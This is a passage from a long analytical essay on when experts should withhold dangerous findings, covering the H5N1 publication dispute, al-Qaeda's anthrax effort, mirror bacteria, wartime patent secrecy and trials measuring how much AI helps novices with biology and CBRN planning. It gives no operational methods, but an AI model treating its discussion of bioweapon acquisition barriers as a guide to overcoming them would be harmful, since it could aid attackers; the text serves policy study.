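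Some secrets in the same field lasted much longer. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his team had known by 1974 of a powerful method for attacking ciphers, and had kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics published the method around 1990. So one idea stayed secret for four years and another for about sixteen, although they concerned many of the same people. An expert who is sure that others will soon find her idea, or that they won't, is probably overconfident.

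### Bird flu papers, 2011–12

By 2011, the bird flu strain H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not pass readily from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records that he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

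The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government. The board mainly feared that somebody would repeat the experiments to cause harm. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it also worried about accidents in laboratories that repeated them for good reasons. Supporters of publication replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which changes to look for. All of the changes in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain, so a pandemic strain might be emerging naturally.

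Virologists disagreed even about the size of the danger, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes. Some thought the death rate was greatly overstated because people with mild cases never went to a hospital and so weren't counted. Others replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30 to 80 per cent.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work, and that people with a legitimate need receive the full versions. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power to enforce this. In January flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in such experiments that eventually lasted about a year. The Dutch government tried to apply export-control law to Fouchier's paper.

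In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The American government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, and the board changed its mind. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

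The board had learned more before its reversal. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) mentions clearer manuscripts, advice from more flu experts, unpublished data on how the disease spread, and security information. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Fouchier told a reporter that his revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. Many people had assumed otherwise after his remarks in Malta.

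But one member of the board, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: redaction could not work because there was no good international way to pass the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The reversal is therefore weaker support for openness than it looks. Some members may have decided that the papers were safe, while others may have backed publication only because redaction was unworkable. Six of the 18 who voted on Fouchier's paper still objected.

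If the board had held firm, the methods would have stayed out of print for a while, but anyone who followed the news already knew that the work could be done. Two laboratories had managed it independently, so other leading virologists could probably have done the same. Redaction would have mattered most for moderately skilled people, and nobody knows how many of them want to start a pandemic. The dispute also did some of the damage the board wanted to prevent because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, arguing loudly in public about whether to release something tells bad actors which approaches experts find most frightening. They recommend assessing the hazard before an experiment begins, and after 2012 the American government adopted rules for vetting some proposals before funding them.

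Nobody has reported misuse of the two papers. Their benefit is also hard to establish, because flu monitors would have tracked many of the same changes without them.

### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' warnings

In the late 1990s, senior American officials feared a biological attack by terrorists and often said so. In November 1997, the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

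The best evidence that al-Qaeda was listening is the message by Ayman al-Zawahiri that cautious experts like to cite. It became public by luck, because Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, needed to replace a broken laptop while covering the war in Afghanistan. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he paid $1,100 for two computers stolen from al-Qaeda's Kabul office the night before the city fell in November 2001. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2002) described hundreds of files dating from early 1997 to the autumn of 2001. The first news stories were careful about who wrote the message. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* said the author was "apparently" al-Zawahiri, a qualification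 that later accounts usually drop.

*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reprints a long passage that al-Zawahiri wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book about such weapons and listed what he found useful. His first point, which included the remark about the enemy's warnings, contrasted al-Qaeda's late interest in the weapons with the enemy's, which dated from before the First World War. He then advised finding a specialist. The two men started a programme the following month on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

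Al-Qaeda's effort to make biological weapons went badly. The Pakistani microbiologist it recruited could not obtain what he needed and kept asking for money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, who had only a bachelor's degree, had to abandon an unfinished laboratory when the American-led invasion of Afghanistan began in October 2001. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal, finds that terrorists have since produced only crude chemical weapons that killed few people.

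Would al-Qaeda have tried anyway? Probably, because several sources date its interest to before Cohen's broadcast:

- George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, dated it to the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground by the Aum Shinrikyo cult in 1995.
- Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American intelligence had known since the early 1990s that Osama bin Laden wanted chemical and biological arms.
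- Pita and Gunaratna describe a committee for weapons of mass destruction within the structure that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s.
- Harmouch (2026) argues that its leaders had long regarded such weapons as an obligation.

Stenersen is more sceptical and suggests that al-Qaeda's interest in using such weapons may have been smaller than people assumed. If so, there is even less reason to think the warnings had much effect. The message fits the earlier evidence if al-Zawahiri meant only that the warnings had made biological weapons look easy, or if he was speaking only for himself and Atef. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie.

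Lewis and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. The message supports the smaller claim that public warnings influenced which weapon two leaders chose to look into, and when. Lewis and colleagues also cite an older case in which an enemy's public statement apparently influenced people planning a war. When the Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that they considered such weapons useful, and developed and used its own in the Second World War.

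Cautious experts also tend to overlook that what attracted al-Zawahiri was largely untrue. He had heard that the weapons were simple to make, but his own people failed to make one. Bostrom defines information hazards as involving only true information, so the episode is much better evidence against exaggerating than for withholding facts. It also supports the expert who told 80,000 Hours that a sober account would deter attackers. Bergen believes that AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers that stopped such groups, which would make it more dangerous to attract their attention and harder to give an account that is both honest and reassuring.

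### Mirror bacteria, from December 2024

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same handedness. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, but several scientists had wanted to, partly out of curiosity about how life works. Some of them came to fear that it might spread without limit, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise it and few natural predators could eat it.

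On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The first author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell and given it up. The group included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and security specialists. They wrote that they had started out sceptical of the danger and had become deeply concerned. They asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it was safe, and that funders not pay for such attempts.

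They chose to speak partly because it was early. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The warning therefore favoured defence over attack to an unusual degree, because anyone who wanted to misuse the idea could do nothing with it for years, whereas a public funder could decline a grant immediately. The idea was already public, since *Wired* magazine had raised the possibility of a mirror-cell catastrophe in 2010. Silence was also dangerous, because well-meaning laboratories were working towards the organism without knowing why they should stop. The physicists at Berkeley had been in much the same position in 1940.

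Critics thought the threat was speculative and worried that a ban might also stop other research. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In *Nature* in 2025, Ting Zhu, whose laboratory builds mirror-image enzymes, argued that a mirror organism remains far out of reach and that fear of it should not halt work on the molecules. The 38 authors had said that they did not want to restrict such molecules, but making ever larger mirror-image parts also makes a mirror cell easier to build. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss at what point this work should stop.

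The attention hazard is the more troubling objection. Far more people know about mirror bacteria now than before December 2024, and a few of those people may one day be able and willing to make the bacteria. If the group had stayed silent, curious scientists would probably have found funding and continued, and the debate would have begun later, with more of the work done. Speaking therefore seems to have been the better choice, but the same reasons would not apply to a danger that somebody could create next month with ordinary equipment.

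### The cases that nobody hears about

Historians can study these decisions because the physicists, cryptographers and virologists involved argued about them in public or left letters. Experts who noticed a danger and never told anyone left no such record. Lewis and colleagues mention rumours of such cases. After Australian researchers reported in 2001 that they had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice, other scientists were rumoured to have obtained alarming results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If the rumours are true, those scientists may have prevented a disaster or withheld a warning that vaccine designers needed, but nobody can count such cases or judge whether silence was the right choice.

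Well-known cases also cluster in periods when people were looking for them. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that before 2001, Western discussions of dangerous biology included little about controlling knowledge, and proposals focused on who could obtain the germs. A worrying paper published in 1985 might therefore have drawn no comment and never become a well-known case.

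Mistaken silence is harder to detect than mistaken speech. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could stop, and they withheld its genetic sequence for that reason. This limited how many laboratories could work on a remedy. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. The error came to light only because the original group shared its material. Otherwise, the case might still be cited as an example of justified secrecy.

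The absence of disaster since the H5N1 papers were published is weak evidence either way. Suppose publication had added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack every year, which would be a terrible risk. The chance of no attack in the 14 years since would still be about 98.6 per cent. Critics and defenders of publication would both have expected these quiet years, so defenders cannot cite them as proof that publication was harmless.

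To do better, historians need to know what the other side was thinking. For fission and al-Qaeda, they have some of the adversary's own documents, from which they learned that the German army had weighed the cost of graphite and that al-Zawahiri had been reading many Western books and journals. For the other three cases, they have almost no such documents.

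## Natural experiments: when secrecy was imposed or lifted

Nobody can know what would have happened if Joliot had kept his results secret in 1939. Natural experiments offer partial evidence about the effects of secrecy, because researchers can compare people whom a law or a war cut off from knowledge with similar people who kept their access. The comparison is most useful when experts did not choose what to keep secret, because the subjects they choose may differ from others in ways nobody can measure.

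### American patents in the Second World War

On 1 July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to impose secrecy on any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not obtain a patent or tell anybody about the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal. From 1941, a breach could bring two years in prison. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, on roughly one application in 25, for inventions such as radar, synthetic rubber and ciphers. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

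The rules favoured secrecy. Reviewers from four agencies judged the applications. A recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it early. The most anxious reviewer therefore decided, as in the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse. One official wrote in 1945 of a "natural tendency" to play it safe.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the mass cancellation to measure how secrecy had affected later invention. He identified 6,353 patents that had once been secret, excluding those from the atomic bomb project, and counted how often later patents cited them. Patent examiners added most citations in that period, to identify earlier inventions similar to the one under review. A citation therefore shows that the later inventor worked on something similar, but not necessarily that they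 had read the earlier patent.

Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents ended up with more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. To keep this difference from misleading him, Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from 1945 stayed hidden for less than a year. For each year, he measured the gap between secret patents and other patents in the same technical class, then examined how that gap had changed since 1940. As a further check, he had 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to keep secret.

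The table gives his results for owners who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), except for the delays in the middle column, which are for all owners. The OSRD ran much of America's wartime research. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true figure probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Year of application | Extra delay before the patent appeared, in years | Change since 1940 in a secret patent's chance of ever receiving a citation, in percentage points |
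|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | (baseline) |
| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 (4.1) |
| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 (3.8) |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 (4.2) |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 (4.4) |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 (4.4) |

Inventions kept secret for less time tended to have more follow-on work. The 1945 estimate has a plausible range of about 4 to 22 points, and the figures for 1941 and 1942 could easily be due to chance. About 86 per cent of patents received at least one citation. Secrecy mainly affected whether an invention had any successors at all, and Gross found no clear effect on the chance of many citations.

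When he included every owner, the effect disappeared. The 1945 estimate for the full sample is 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.7, because OSRD contractors showed no loss. Contractors could ask permission to describe a secret invention to trusted people, especially military suppliers. If that explains the difference, secrecy did little damage to later work as long as the knowledge still reached people who could build on it. But contractors also had the government as a customer, which may have kept their research going regardless of who knew about the inventions.

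Gross's main worry was that the reviewers' standards had changed. If they had become stricter during the war, the secret patents of 1945 would have been more important than those of 1940 and would have attracted more citations anyway. The share of applications that reviewers made secret, among those they considered, rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945. Reviewers may have become less strict, in which case Gross has understated the harm, or examiners may have learned to send them only the stronger candidates, in which case he may have overstated it. Features that usually predict citations, such as a patent's length, stayed steady, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Owners also cited their own secret patents as often as one would expect, which supports his case because an order could not hide an invention from its inventor.

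The citation record begins only in February 1947, so Gross also traced new technical words. New words from secret patents of 1940 spread less in later patent titles than other new words from that year, but the pattern reversed for 1943 and 1944. This matches the citation results, but fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents, so there are only a handful for each year.

Patents filed three or four years after a secret patent were less likely to cite it if it had been kept secret for a long time, but the difference faded among later patents. Secrecy seems to have delayed inventors' work on these ideas rather than permanently prevented it.

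### What happened to the inventors

The orders also seem to have driven some owners out of the affected fields. Gross compared owners who had each received at least one order, adjusting for how active they had been before the war. An owner whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with hardly any secret applications. The plausible range is wide, from 9 to 45 points. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among small owners, with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was 67 points in 1946–50. Large owners and OSRD contractors showed no clear drop.

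An owner who stops patenting may have stopped inventing or switched to trade secrets. Gross thinks the small owners mostly cut back on research, because he would expect large firms to be the most likely to switch to trade secrets. The end of the war could also explain why small owners stopped patenting. Demand for military equipment collapsed in 1945, and a small firm that had entered a field because of the war might have left it even without a secrecy order.

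Secrecy also kept products off the market for a while. Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, printed product catalogues. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

### Did the orders keep the secrets?

Gross also looked for the new words in the full text of other patents and in the millions of books that Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. There was no such jump for words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but let through. Since the secret inventions were the more important ones, people would probably have written about them earlier if they had been free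 to.

So the orders apparently kept the inventions out of print, but an enemy could still have learned about them through spies, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. The orders may not have been the only cause, because other wartime controls also restricted what people published, and peace gave civilian firms new reasons to write about radar. Gross did not try to estimate how much harm the secrecy had prevented. He also could not determine how much it had harmed the country as a whole, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

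Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which limited each order to one year, with the option of renewal, and added a right of appeal. Orders are now rare. The office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) matched inventions kept secret under the act with comparable ones. They report that secrecy was associated with far fewer follow-on inventions, measured both by citations and by how closely the texts of later patents resembled the secret ones. The shortfall continued after the secrecy ended, and they too write of a lost generation of inventions. But matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, and officials may have seen something in an application that its text and category do not show. The study is valuable mainly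 because it reaches a similar result to Gross's by a different method.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War separated whole scientific communities that had been reading each other's work for decades, whereas a secrecy order hides one invention. The separation continued after the fighting because Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

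Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, documented the break partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard in about 26 days. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in 1923. Germany also sent no mathematicians to the world congresses of 1920 and 1924, after sending 70 in 1912.

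Scientists soon cited much less recent work by the other side. Its share of their citations fell by 22 percentage points (standard error 3.3) relative to work from their own country, or about 85 per cent of its pre-war level. Most of them had probably not seen the new papers. Hostility is a less likely explanation, because they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before. Scientists in neutral countries showed no similar decline.

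To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues counted the papers that 8,734 scientists, all in university posts by 1914, published in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on their own country's. Before the war, for example, 32 per cent of the leading papers that American biochemists cited came from what became the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists.

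After 1914, scientists in fields like American biochemistry published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had kept pace with fields like American biology. The standard error implies a range of roughly 9 to 57 per cent fewer. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, already tiny, fell almost to zero. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

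The estimated loss was larger when the missing research was of higher quality. It was about twice as large for reliance on the top 1 per cent of papers, ranked by citations over the following century, as for reliance on the top 3 per cent. An expert who withholds only her best result may therefore harm her field more than one who withholds a dozen minor results.

War could have reduced output in many other ways, and this is the main threat to the study. Iaria and colleagues tested several of them:

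- They allowed for fighting on a country's territory and for its military and civilian deaths.
- They matched more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers.
- They removed chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas.
- They counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own side, in case enemy editors had been turning him away.

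The result held in all four. When they looked only at the United States, where no battles took place, output in the dependent fields again declined after 1914, though the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Some doubts remain. Losing contact with enemy countries should have hurt more than delayed post from allies. The estimates are in that order, but in the main analysis the difference could be due to chance. The dependent scientists' relative output also had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. They may never have caught up, or something else may have been holding their fields back, in which case missing journals explain only part of the loss.

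The study also offers little direct evidence about newcomers, since everyone in it already had a university post when the war began. Among these established scientists, the more productive half lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. They had more papers to lose, but their losses still suggest that a quiet field can harm senior people as well as outsiders.

### Secrecy by order and secrecy by choice

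Unlike these inventors and scientists, a senior researcher who declines to answer a student's question can decide case by case. If he withholds only what is very dangerous and of little use to others, each silence will do less harm than the average secrecy order. But he has no particular reason to choose that carefully, because most of the harm falls on other people.

Wartime secrecy orders denied inventors a patent and often any sales, losses that an expert who chooses to stay silent does not face. Small firms may have left a field because it was no longer profitable, not because they lacked information, so their departure is poor evidence about voluntary silence. The missing follow-on work is better evidence, though some of it may be missing because no product was on sale to inspire it.

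The orders had one advantage over voluntary silence: they ended. In November 1945, thousands of finished inventions became available on a single day, and within a few years inventors were building on them. Gregory Breit's committee had planned a similar release for the withheld fission papers. An expert who merely avoids a subject has often written nothing down, so there may be no document to release when the danger has passed, and no date that would prompt anyone to ask for one. The harm from voluntary silence could therefore last longer than the effect in Gross's data, which faded.

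Voluntary silence is also easier for someone else to break. A rival who has the same idea can publish it, which limits both the harm that one expert's silence does to her field and the protection it gives. The boycott of German science did more damage than any single expert could by keeping quiet, because it removed colleagues, letters and conferences all at once. The damage would come closer to that if all of a field's senior members avoided the same subjects.

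### Software flaws and the fixed delay

Software security researchers use *coordinated disclosure* to avoid open-ended secrecy. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publication. The maker uses the time to write a patch, and users install it. If the maker has done nothing by that date, the finder normally publishes anyway. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, usually allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90.

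The deadline matters because makers patch more slowly while a flaw is secret. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared flaws before and after they became public. Once a flaw was public, a maker that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. A second set of data gave consistent results. The true effect of publicity may be smaller, because some finders go public when attackers are already using the flaw, which would hurry the maker anyway.

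Publication also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker patched a flaw that the public had not heard of, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers probably found the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks. However, decoys measure how often attackers try, not how much damage they do, and an attack on a patched flaw harms only people who have not installed the patch.

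Silence did not keep every flaw from attackers either. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose sharply, by as much as 100,000-fold. A few capable attackers had been exploiting the flaws while they were secret, and publication then brought in many less capable ones. The study could include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, so it may well understate how long the best-hidden attacks last.

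Together, these studies support a short silence with a fixed end over immediate publication or indefinite secrecy. How long it should last depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw themselves, and AI is changing that. Attackers can use tools similar to those entered in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At the final in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them.

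Suppose attackers have a 1 per cent chance each month of finding a particular flaw, or about 3 per cent over a three-month delay. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 15 per cent, the three-month chance rises to about 39 per cent, and the delay protects users much less. This is a reason for shorter deadlines, but only where makers can keep up. AI can help write patches, but somebody, in many projects a volunteer, still has to check that each report is real and that the patch breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the patch, and they have less time to do so if attackers can quickly work out the flaw from it. Making flaws easier to find therefore helps defenders when software updates itself within hours, but it helps attackers when the target is something like hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years.

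Biology is more like the hospital equipment. Coordinated disclosure depends on a maker who can fix the flaw, would be embarrassed not to, and can send the fix to everyone. No such maker exists for a weakness in the human immune system, so Steven Byrnes is right to object to a ninety-day rule for pandemic hazards. Publishing at the deadline would inform attackers while the weakness was still there.

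A private warning can still be worthwhile in biology when the recipient can act at once. A company that makes DNA to order can start refusing a suspicious sequence as soon as it knows what to look for. The biologist who warned it would then have good reason not to publish anything until other suppliers were refusing the sequence too.

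## Controlled experiments on access to information

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork in the wartime studies by assigning access to information themselves, usually at random. Ethics committees would not let them hand out real weapon secrets, so they set harmless tasks. Some experiments test whether extra help makes people better at tasks an attacker would have to master. Others test whether people solve problems better when those with relevant knowledge share it.

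### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of dangerous skills in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, without the filters that normally screen dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

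For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

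Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a difference. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. A trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

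Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with it, and anything from 15 to 52 is plausible. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made novices five or ten times as capable, but it does not show that they made no difference.

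Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But people who used the models more did no better on that task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Perhaps videos of lab work teach part of what a student usually learns by watching a colleague.

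Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the one for the AI group was much too high. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be hard, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half the internet group managed it. An expert who withholds a method is also guessing what a stranger could do with it, usually without a trial to correct the guess.

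The internet group had the published literature, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, but 71 of its 76 members failed. This suggests that most beginners with access to published information are far from able to use it, which is somewhat reassuring about papers that only a skilled reader could apply. The five successes are less reassuring because these people had almost no experience, although they worked on separate, simplified tasks with materials that a real attacker would have had to obtain. The trial had no group without access to published methods, so it does not show how much harder the work would have been if experts had kept those methods secret.

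### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Another possible explanation is that the models made mistakes. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

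Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks. They worked for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the think tank RAND. They examined one task in which participants had to choose the right starting materials, which they could do on a computer, before doing anything by hand. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of their choices as correct. Only 12 people finished the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

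But many of the 56 had requested several items, and only some of those were right. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants were using the wrong materials and another four were using the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did (41 per cent). Those 29 may have been the most capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. Still, manual skill was a smaller barrier than it had first appeared.

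The reanalysis strengthens the case for withholding exact details, at least for steps of this kind. A correct method could be all a reader needs if he fails because he keeps making wrong choices, though it would not help him much if he lacked the manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so novices might gain more from them. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of the newer models by November 2026, when the AI developer Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it was in the early stages of its own trial. An older laboratory pilot with complete beginners, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to give a statistically significant result.

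### Tests and plans on paper

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people without biological training hard questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with AI, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

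On one test of solving problems in virology experiments, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. Experts without AI scored 22 per cent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices with AI often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they were not using the models as well as they could. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent on that test on their own.

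One unplanned result in the same study bears on experts' silence. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the problem was based. The advantage of AI disappeared, and participants who had it scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.58 for those who did not. Perhaps much of the models' help on other problems comes from finding the right document. If so, an expert who tells people which old paper matters may help a novice about as much as a chatbot would, which is an example of an attention hazard. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem and some of the models refused to help with it.

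In other experiments, people write plans and experts grade them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The planners were non-experts, most with at least one relevant college course. Some used a model from the start, some never had one, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. The graders, who did not know which planners had used the model, confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Several of the researchers worked for Amazon, whose safety rules the study served, so an independent replication would be useful. The paper also describes a similar RAND exercise with 15 teams and the models of summer 2023, which found no significant difference.

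A plan that impresses a grader may still fail in practice, so these studies test only part of the ability to cause harm. They also differ in what they compare the model with. Gupta and colleagues used a search engine. Reflection compared its new model with Kimi K3, another company's model, to measure how much danger its own release would add. That comparison is better for deciding whether to release a model. But if each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, the danger could grow in small steps, none of which looks serious.

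### People with more skill

None of these trials settles what a trained biologist could do with the same help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, while specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of middling ability. The idea is plausible, but Hong and colleagues could not test it properly because they excluded everyone with more than two weeks of laboratory experience. Among those who took part, they found no sign that more experienced participants benefited more.

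Studies that compare AI systems with experts give some idea of what a skilled user can now delegate. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on problems that combine biology with programming and ranked their scores against those of human experts. It found that leading systems performed at expert level. One model also wrote working instructions for a laboratory robot, which then carried out a standard procedure. A robot can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, though someone still has to own the robot and notice when it goes wrong.

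The two teams that tested novices also had to decide how much of their results to publish. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to approve publication. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their findings were an attention hazard, but published them without operational detail because concealing them would have hindered people who design safeguards. If both teams had stayed silent, the exaggerated forecasts would probably still be the best public evidence.

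### A contest with the answers on display

Sharing information can also help people do useful work, though it may give them less reason to try. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested both effects on TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. They randomly assigned 733 volunteers to three groups matched by skill. Each group had two weeks to write software for analysing genetic sequences, a real problem from Harvard Medical School.

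One group could read every attempt as soon as its author submitted it. A second group kept all attempts private until the end, and a third kept them private for a week and then shared everything. Everyone could see the scores. In the group that kept attempts private until the end, the five best programs won prizes each week. In the group that shared immediately, half the money went to people whose earlier attempts the winners said they had used.

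| | Shared at once | Shared after a week | Private to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 244 | 244 | 245 |
| People who submitted anything | 33 | 43 | 46 |
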